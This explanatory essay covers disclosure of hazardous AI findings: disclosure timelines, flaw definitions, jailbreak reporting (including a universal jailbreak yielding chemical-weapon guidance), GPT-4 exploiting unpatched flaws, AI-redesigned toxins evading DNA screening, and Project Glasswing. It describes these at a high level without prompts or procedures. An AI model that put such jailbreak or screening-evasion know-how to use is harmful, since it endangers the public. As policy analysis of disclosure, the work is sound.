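# Whom to notify of a hazardous AI finding when there is no bug to fix and no vendor to fix it

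## What coordinated disclosure assumes, and the AI findings it does not fit

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the software industry's usual way of handling a dangerous discovery. Whoever finds a security flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, gives them some time to do so, and then publishes it. The practice is a compromise between two older positions. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) summarises both. Opponents of any disclosure argued that publishing a flaw shows attackers how to exploit it. The "full disclosure" movement answered that people can protect themselves only from dangers they know about, and that publicity makes vendors fix flaws sooner.

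AI models now find many ordinary software flaws, and coordinated disclosure handles those fairly well. But people also make hazardous discoveries about AI models, or with their help, that don't involve a flaw. They might find that a model can carry out a cyberattack, or that a smaller computer than anyone had supposed will be able to break a cipher protecting a great deal of money. There is nothing to repair in such cases, and often no one who could make a repair. The software security field settled years ago whom to notify about a bug, but the question is still open for these findings.

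### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) divides disclosure into phases and assigns each to particular roles. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has relayed reports between finders and software makers since 1988.

Coordinated disclosure starts with a finder, who may be an independent researcher, a company, or an AI developer running its models over other people's code. The finder describes the flaw in enough detail for others to reproduce it and sends the report to the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. The vendor should acknowledge the report promptly; CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, suggests two to three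 business days. The vendor then checks the claim, ranks it against other work and develops a fix. Throughout this period, those who know about the flaw keep it from the public, which is called an embargo. Once the fix is ready, the vendor and finder publish an advisory, normally with an identifier from the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. Users still have to install the fix, so CERT/CC places the release of a patch in the middle of the process rather than at the end.

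A coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and those who must act, joins when the vendor does not answer, when the finder and vendor are in dispute, or when many vendors ship the same faulty component. A leak becomes more likely as more people are included and the embargo gets longer. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should be done with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to know.

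Embargoes have time limits, partly to keep vendors moving. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI developer's bug-finding programme, describes the industry's long-standing convention as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Project Zero, Google's bug-finding team, had a slightly different rule under its *90+30 policy*. If the vendor released a patch within 90 days of receiving the report, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If no patch came, it published on day 90, though a vendor that was nearly finished could get a grace period of 14 days. For a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, the 90-day limit dropped to 7 days. Under OpenAI's more lenient *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, publication usually waits until the vendor or maintainer agrees.

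These periods are shrinking. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero abolished the extra 30 days, so details now come out 90 days after the report whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. If a vendor patches on day 83, users now have a week to install the update before details come out, instead of a month. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra month no longer protected users, because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Vendors consulted by Project Zero objected to an abrupt cut, mainly because it would expose unfixed flaws while they were still speeding up their repairs. Project Zero staged the reductions as a concession to them.

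Three days later Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced limits of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. After a patch, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before giving full technical details, and it will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30. Anthropic argues that the old periods were based on the assumptions that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug soon, and that neither is true any more.

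That argument is about how long the deadline should be. Both 30-day and 90-day deadlines require a defect to report and someone who can repair it.

### A broken rule, and somebody to mend it

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as any condition or behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), uses nearly the same wording, but in its definition the behaviour or condition itself violates the policy. A security policy here is a rule about who may do what with a system. It may be explicit, such as a written rule that only an account's owner may read its files, or implicit, such as the unwritten rule that opening a picture should not give a stranger control of your computer.

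So the test for a vulnerability is whether a rule has been broken, regardless of how much harm the behaviour could do. People buy remote technical support software so that one person can take over another person's computer. If a stranger can do the same without the owner's permission, the software has a serious vulnerability, even though the action on the screen may be identical.

Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability can result from design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems or changes in the surroundings, not only from programming mistakes. But the definition also describes a vulnerability as a "likely unintended" feature, and disclosure already has a way to close reports about intended ones. Project Zero's *Reporting transparency 2025* lists three outcomes for a report: Fixed, Working as Intended, and Won't Fix. The last two are easy to confuse. On the dashboard where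 Anthropic tracks its own reports, "won't fix" covers a real bug that the maintainer will probably leave alone, for instance because the faulty code is hard to reach. "Working as intended" means that the vendor denies there is a bug, and so has no obligation to issue a patch, however hazardous the behaviour may be.

Coordinated disclosure also needs a party with the power to change the product. CERT/CC writes that the vendor is in most cases the party best placed to correct a flaw at its origin. In their guide, CISA and its partners borrow a definition of "supplier" as the party typically "responsible for and capable of" investigating reports and developing fixes. ISO/IEC wrote its standard for vendors. Even a capable owner may be slow, but the finder still has someone to notify. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches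 for 629, about one in eight.

### Four kinds of finding

Whether a thing is defective and whether anyone can change it are independent of each other. Crossing the two gives four kinds of finding.

| | Somebody can change it at the source | Nobody can change it at the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | A coding error in a maintained product | A weakness in an abandoned product, or in a whole class of models |
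| **Not defective** | A hosted model that does a hazardous task well because its developer built it to | A better code-breaking algorithm |

Coordinated disclosure exists to handle coding errors. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, discovered one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model also built a working attack, which Anthropic explains would let someone forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. The library is supposed to reject forged certificates, so this was clearly an error, and its maintainers fixed the code.

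Coordinated disclosure stalls when there is no maintainer to fix the problem. This can happen simply because a company has stopped supporting an old product. CERT/CC faced a more unusual case when it issued a warning about classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Every classifier trained this way is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that the model sorts them wrongly. CERT/CC asks with whom it should have coordinated. The inventors of gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not fix any deployed system. The developers of affected products could do more, but nobody has a list of those products or a reliable way to identify them.

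Even when the affected parties can be listed, the finder has to notify each of them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, who use the broader word "flaw" to cover safety as well as security, point out in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that recipients of AI reports do not share them by default. Someone who discovers a weakness common to many models must therefore report it to each developer separately. Piao, Li and Woods found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) that more than a third of AI vendors have no channel for reports. For patterns that run through many software projects, Anthropic promises in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to notify the affected parties before publication. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the finder knows who those parties are.

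Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the third kind, a hazardous competence with an owner. Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations used it to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly a month, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. An outside researcher who showed that the model could break into well-defended software would have been telling Anthropic what it was already announcing, and there would have been no malfunction to report. The researcher could still have notified Anthropic, which controlled the servers the model ran on and could restrict access, train the model differently or keep it from the public. In May 2026 Anthropic was keeping it from the public, on the ground that no company yet had strong enough safeguards.

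This control is less complete than a software vendor's control over a bug. Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, and it cannot change their models by changing its own. Control also depends on the developer hosting the model itself. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, it cannot recall the copies, so a hazardous competence in that model belongs on the right-hand side of the table.

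The remaining case is results that nobody owns. Most cryptocurrencies depend on the difficulty of working out the private key that authorises payments from its public key. This problem is called the 256-bit elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, and a large enough quantum computer could solve it using Shor's algorithm. Babbush and Neven, both at Google, reported two new quantum circuits (sequences of elementary operations) for running the algorithm. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units, each made of hundreds of physical qubits) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million Toffoli gates. Babbush and Neven estimate that a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish in a few minutes, which reduces the number of physical qubits needed by a factor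 of about twenty.

No one can patch that. Elliptic curves have not changed, and the circuits would work just as well if a different team or an AI model had found them. The cryptocurrencies could also be seen as the defective product, and Babbush and Neven do speak of vulnerabilities. A blockchain can move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to resist quantum computers. But a decentralised currency has no vendor to make the move for its users, a difficulty CERT/CC had already raised about blockchains in general. Many people would therefore need to prepare, including some who own coins but have never heard of an elliptic curve. Babbush and Neven engaged with the US government and then published their estimates, but withheld the circuits.

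### The safeguard and the competence beneath it

Many reports about AI models belong in two boxes of the table at once. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what these safeguards are meant to block. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed the AI company xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the only reply was automatic.

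That email contained a defect in the company's own model. An input broke the company's rule about what the model should refuse, and the company could have changed the safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, also compare programmes for reporting bypassed safeguards with ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Google is less optimistic and says that such problems take long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two sides disagree about how hard the repair is, but both assume that the developer is the one to make it.

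The email also contained a capability finding, evidence that the model could give guidance on a chemical weapon at all. Fixing the safeguard does not remove that capability, which remains available to anyone who finds another jailbreak. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. Seeing that the model answered is enough to confirm a jailbreak, but confirming the capability takes an expert who can judge whether the guidance would work.

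A model's dangerous capability can be discovered without a jailbreak. Anthropic lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. If one of them discovered that a model could disable a hospital's network, no safeguard would have failed, so there would be no bypass to report.

Withdrawing a hosted model deals with both the weakness in its safeguards and its hazardous competence. The US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. But withdrawal also stops every harmless use, and it does nothing about a rival model with the same skill.

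The developer is the obvious first party to tell about a bypassed safeguard. There are four views on whom to tell about the competence, or about a discovery like the quantum circuits. The first is that finders should go to the model's developer, who knows the system best and can restrict it or train it differently. The second is that they should first warn those exposed to the harm, such as software maintainers or companies that make DNA to order, because these groups can strengthen their defences whichever model an attacker uses. The third is that a government clearing house should receive such findings, check them and pass them to whoever has to act. The fourth is that finders should tell everyone at once, since the people at risk may be too many to warn in private and a finding will not stay secret if others can rediscover it.

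## The view that the model's developer should be told

The case for telling the developer about a hazardous capability is that the developer can change its model even if nothing in it is broken.

### Changing a model that works as intended

Developers have several ways to make a working model less dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes training models to handle biological requests that could serve either research or harm, and building systems to detect misuse and enforce the company's rules, which can include banning users. A developer can also limit a capability to vetted users. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises this kind of access to qualified defenders.

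Anthropic combined several of these measures when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block hazardous requests or answers.

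In July Anthropic published a list of what those classifiers should block. "Prohibited" tasks, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" tasks, such as penetration testing, are everyday work for security professionals, but Anthropic blocks them until it has a better way to limit them to people it can trust. It allows many "low-risk dual use" tasks, including finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and it intends to allow all benign ones, such as debugging. None of these categories depends on a malfunction, so Anthropic could move a task into a stricter category if an outsider showed that Fable 5 was more dangerous at it than Anthropic had realised.

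An AI developer is better placed than a software vendor in two respects. A change to a hosted model reaches every user at once, while a patch protects only those who install it. The developer can also search past use of the model for patterns of misuse, as Anthropic does, and so may find out whether anyone has already exploited the ability. The finder has only one party to contact and does not need to work out who might be attacked. These advantages apply only while the developer hosts the model itself.

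### Whether an intended competence counts as a flaw

A developer can still reject a report as out of scope. The main proposals for AI flaw reporting differ in how they define a flaw, and some of their definitions exclude intended capabilities.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) count behaviour as a flaw only if it is unexpected and falls outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state both in a public document called an extended model card. The intent is what the model is for, with measurable targets where possible. The scope sets the model's limits and lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. A finder would submit sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card, and could appeal to an independent panel if the developer rejected the report. Cattell and colleagues want a separate standard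 for each model because people expect machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one message is behaving normally, so a complaint about it has to be judged against a stated error rate.

This suits reports of bias and error, but it excludes most dangerous skills. If a developer advertises a skill, as Anthropic did with finding vulnerabilities, that skill is part of what the model is intended to do, so nobody can report it as a flaw.

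Cattell and colleagues provide one way around this. Under a "common use" clause, a use that the card does not mention comes into scope once enough people adopt it. The panel may also decide that a problem outside the scope deserves public disclosure because of its potential impact. But it must first establish that the use is common, and very few people ask a chatbot to troubleshoot experiments on a dangerous virus.

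Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition in *FLARE-AI*, drawn partly from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, extended beyond security. Because the policy can be implicit, the developer's model card no longer settles whether something is a flaw. A company could not dismiss a report that its model helps people make a nerve agent just because it had never written a policy against that. The definition still requires a policy, though, and it is hard to name one that Mythos 5 violates when it finds vulnerabilities for partners who received it for that purpose.

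FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, avoids this difficulty by also accepting reports of hazards, which are conditions that may lead to a harmful incident. A hazard does not have to break any rule, so a capability finding qualifies. But most powerful tools could lead to an incident, so many other things qualify too, and someone has to sort the reports.

### Getting one report to many developers

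To find out how reporting works at present, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, or how each one handled anonymity and publication. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
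- The systems accept different kinds of problem and classify them in incompatible ways.
- They collect different information. One OpenAI form has 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Most ask for the model's name but not for its version or how the user reached it, which developers need to know to make a fix.
- Recipients rarely coordinate with others, and there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.
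- Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material.

FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the normal process, and the reporter gets guidance on where to go instead. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Someone reporting that a model can carry out a cyberattack might answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and would then see questions about malicious use. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory.

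The system then suggests recipients. The reporter can choose from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, and each one chosen receives the same machine-readable report. By default FLARE-AI stores nothing, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that would be a target for attackers. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues changed the form in response. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker fixes, and developers remain free to ignore the reports they receive.

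*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI security, argues that attempts to adapt existing disclosure processes are "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability. Ownership is especially unclear when the same flaw appears in many models. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable" in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which summarises the 2025 proposal for handling them. Reporting a transferable flaw before developers have dealt with it is riskier than reporting an ordinary one, because a leak would expose many systems. Listing everyone affected is also hard, because companies build models into products without telling the public.

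They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and pass them to data providers, model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and help handle requests to extend it.

That would work reasonably well for a jailbreak that affects ten models, since each developer would want to repair its own safeguards. A capability shared by ten models is harder to deal with, because a developer that restricts a skill its rivals still offer may lose customers without making anyone much safer. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Developers do have a place to discuss such findings. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out an arrangement in March 2025 between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,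 including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It covers sharing information about "capabilities of concern", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm, and puts them in a separate category from vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants must first sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Someone who broke the safeguards and found that the model could correctly answer questions about nerve agents would therefore need permission to warn others about that ability as well as the jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

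Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. The agreements would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their criteria for grading severity, keep their reporting channels open all year and routinely share jailbreak data with one another. In the longer term, an independent body would grade severity, notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and publish figures on how long fixes take. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have drawn up principles for similar programmes, according to Professional Security. Most of these proposals concern safeguards, but they would also make it easier to report the underlying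 capabilities that safeguards are meant to block.

### What OpenAI did about GPT-4's hacking ability

An early capability finding is a fairly clean test of the developer's role. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, studied 15 software flaws that were public but that some computer owners had not yet patched. They gave language models tools and let them attack copies of the vulnerable systems in a sealed test environment. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws within five attempts when given their public descriptions, but only one without them. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two standard scanning programs exploited none.

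Only one of the models tested had the ability, and a single company owned it, so this case supports the developer-first view about as strongly as any case could. Fang and colleagues told OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts, the instructions they had given the model, to the public. They agreed, and offered the prompts only on request. Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, quotes OpenAI's public reply, which thanked the researchers and said that the company was always working to make its systems more robust against such abuse. Neither the reply nor the paper mentions a specific change to GPT-4.

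OpenAI's only specific response on record was to limit what the researchers published. That probably slowed down anyone hoping to copy the work, but the program that ran the model was only 91 lines long, so another skilled team could have written its own. Limiting publication also did nothing for the owners of unpatched computers, who could have removed the danger by installing updates. Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, addressed them through the press, advising organisations to follow good security practice.

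OpenAI had stronger options. Kang suggested a limited model for the public and a less restricted one for authorised developers. Anthropic made a similar split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two years later. Such a split takes a useful skill away from many honest users. Notifying the developer allows it to make that trade-off but does not oblige it to.

### Answers to outsiders in 2025 and 2026

A finding about virology drew a more substantial response. In 2025 the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released a test of how well models could troubleshoot difficult laboratory work on viruses. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. No safeguard had failed and nothing had malfunctioned. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising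 Biohazard Fears* reported that the researchers had sent their results to the major developers months before publication. xAI responded with a risk management framework that promised virology safeguards for future versions of its Grok model. According to eWeek, the measures included refusal training, filters and "circuit breakers" for harmful outputs.

AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* goes further and says that xAI had already added safeguards because of the paper. On either account, outsiders reported a capability rather than a bug, and a developer acted on the report. But the researchers had wanted developers to do more, by keeping the most dual-use virology skills out of public systems and providing them only to vetted scientists.

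Six months later, xAI sent only an automatic reply to Barton-Cooper's email about chemical weapons. Some of the difference may be because the virology results came from two organisations and were about to become public, whereas Barton-Cooper was one person with private screenshots. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also stay silent because their own record of a danger could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Even an established tester is not guaranteed a result. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and has found that they listen but dispute how serious a problem is and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

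A dispute of that sort took two models offline in June 2026. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to US officials during a call about something else. The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and then banned foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

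The two sides disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same thing and that its safeguards had no flaw. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, agreed. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the model had done what it was meant to do. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

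Anthropic's own later tests supported its position. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same attack code. But Anthropic had a new product on sale, which gave it an obvious interest in the outcome. A finder who tells only the developer leaves the assessment to a company with that kind of interest.

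Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The developer could restrict the behaviour, but it did so under government pressure and only in its own model.

Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise it because anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic is also drafting a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of such jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than those tools scores zero, regardless of the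 other criteria.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored above zero if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could. A jailbreak that lets a model do the same thing today scores zero. A developer can reasonably decide what to fix first this way, since restricting one model achieves little when its rivals have the same skill. But a skill's score can fall to zero just as most attackers gain access to it, when their potential targets have more reason to hear about it.

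## The view that those exposed to the harm should be told first

The targets of an attack can often protect themselves without any change to the model used in it. A hospital that installs its software updates is safer from attacks by GPT-4, its successors and human hackers who know the same flaws. On this view, the finder should first notify whoever can make the attack fail.

CERT/CC's guide puts the vendor first because it is usually best placed to correct the flaw, whether or not it was careless. The argument for first telling those exposed to the harm extends this reasoning to dangers that nobody can correct at the source. A harmful act needs both a capability and a weak point to use it on, and whoever controls the weak point can close it, even if the capability lies in a published algorithm or in a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That party can take the vendor's place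 in the usual sequence of a private report, some time to prepare, and then publication. The finder also avoids having to argue with a developer over whether a skill counts as a flaw.

The people worth telling are those who can act on a warning, so "exposed" is a slightly misleading word for them. Someone whom a toxin might poison can do little with a warning, but a company that makes DNA to order can do a lot by refusing to make the DNA for that toxin. The finder needs a list of such defenders, preferably a short one, because they all have to keep the warning private while they work.

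### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Microsoft had a short list of parties to notify. Scientists who design a protein on a computer rely on commercial companies to make the DNA that encodes it, and those companies use software to screen orders for dangerous proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls DNA synthesis a choke point for this reason and reports a gap in the screening.

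A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AI design tools can propose a different chain that folds into much the same shape, and the developers of the screening software had not necessarily planned for such engineered sequences. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a bioscientist on his team, found that the tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening would miss them. They were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, and wrote up their first results in October 2023.

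In the full study, called the Paraphrase Project, the researchers used open-source tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested four commercial screening systems on them. *Study*, an article on the German technology news site heise, reports that the systems reliably recognised the original proteins but were unreliable on the redesigned ones. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* goes further, saying that most of the redesigned toxins might have evaded screening. The researchers worked entirely in computer simulation, which they also used to estimate which variants would probably still work, since a variant that evades screening but has lost its function is not dangerous.

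Telling the design tools' developers would have achieved little. The tools were working as intended, anyone could already run them, and scientists use the same methods to develop medicines and antidotes to snake venom. But the screening software had owners who could update it. For them, Microsoft had found a fairly ordinary gap in a maintained product. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* therefore uses software security terms, calling the gap a "zero-day" (a flaw not yet known to those who could fix it) and the updates "patches".

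A small group at the workshop agreed that the problem was real. Microsoft then worked on it confidentially for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and the team distributed a patch to synthesis companies worldwide. The team delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted the patch. The paper came out in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the first technical report. That delay was nearly eight times as long as a 90-day embargo. No deadline forced slow companies to act, so the arrangement depended on everyone involved wanting to finish.

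The patches greatly improved detection, particularly of the variants most likely to keep working, though some potentially dangerous ones still got through. An updated screen works against any of the design tools Microsoft tested, no matter who runs them, which no change to a single tool could have achieved. But it only covers orders placed with companies that screen, and later tools may produce variants it misses. Birte Platow of TU Dresden described the situation to heise as a constant race between attack and defence.

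Publishing the paper raised a second question about whom to tell, because its data and code could help an attacker. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. The researchers settled on tiered access, run by a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS groups the material by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers requesting access must state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

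The scheme also lets IBBIS declassify material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the programme going. It knows of no earlier case in which a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. The synthesis companies got the remedy first. Everyone else could then read the general finding, and vetted researchers could apply for the details.

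### How dangerous the gap was

The companies acted without knowing how serious the threat was, since nobody had made any of the redesigned proteins. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig criticised the study on this ground in heise's article, and noted that producing a dangerous protein still takes considerable expertise. Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University objected that the paper gave the impression scientists had ignored the subject, when they had been working on it for two or three years. If Meiler is right, the general worry was never much of a secret, and keeping the work confidential protected only the specific results.

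Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later ran a laboratory test, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, 2025). They found that the design tools could produce variants whose predicted structure resembled the original's, but these variants did not necessarily keep its activity. The tools could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening. Testing the variants also took a lot of time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

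So the gap was probably less dangerous than the simulations suggested. Horvitz and Wittmann also worked on the laboratory study, which makes the result more convincing, since they had no obvious reason to play down their own discovery. That doesn't make the warning a mistake, because updating screening software is a small burden even if the threat turns out to be small, and the patches were already in place when the laboratory results arrived. Finders would need stronger evidence before asking defenders for something expensive or disruptive. Ikonomova and colleagues also say "not yet", since their result applies only to the tools of the time.

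### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had many more defenders to deal with in April 2026, because almost any organisation that runs software could be attacked by someone with a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

The model's hacking skill had no vendor in the usual sense. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that its ability to hack came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. Removing the skill might well have made the model a worse programmer, and other developers would soon have similar models.

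By contrast, there were people who could fix the flaws the model found. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported the flaws to each project's maintainers, who fixed them all.

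Anthropic had thus turned one unfixable finding into thousands of fixable ones. This is the best practical argument for telling the exposed parties first, but the approach may run into trouble because someone has to do the work for each finding.

When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it named eleven partner organisations, including the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security company Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code, and they agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they were able. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and up to $100 million in free use. After the free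 use, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

These partners received more than a warning, because they could search their own code with the model. A company that does this is both the finder and the vendor, so it has nobody to notify and no embargo to negotiate, and it can start the repair the day it finds the flaw. Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and judged the false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, according to Anthropic's May update.

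Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and sent reports to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By 22 May it had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Business customers using Claude Security, a separate Anthropic tool with a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, without going through coordinated disclosure or waiting for volunteers.

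### Whether maintainers can keep up

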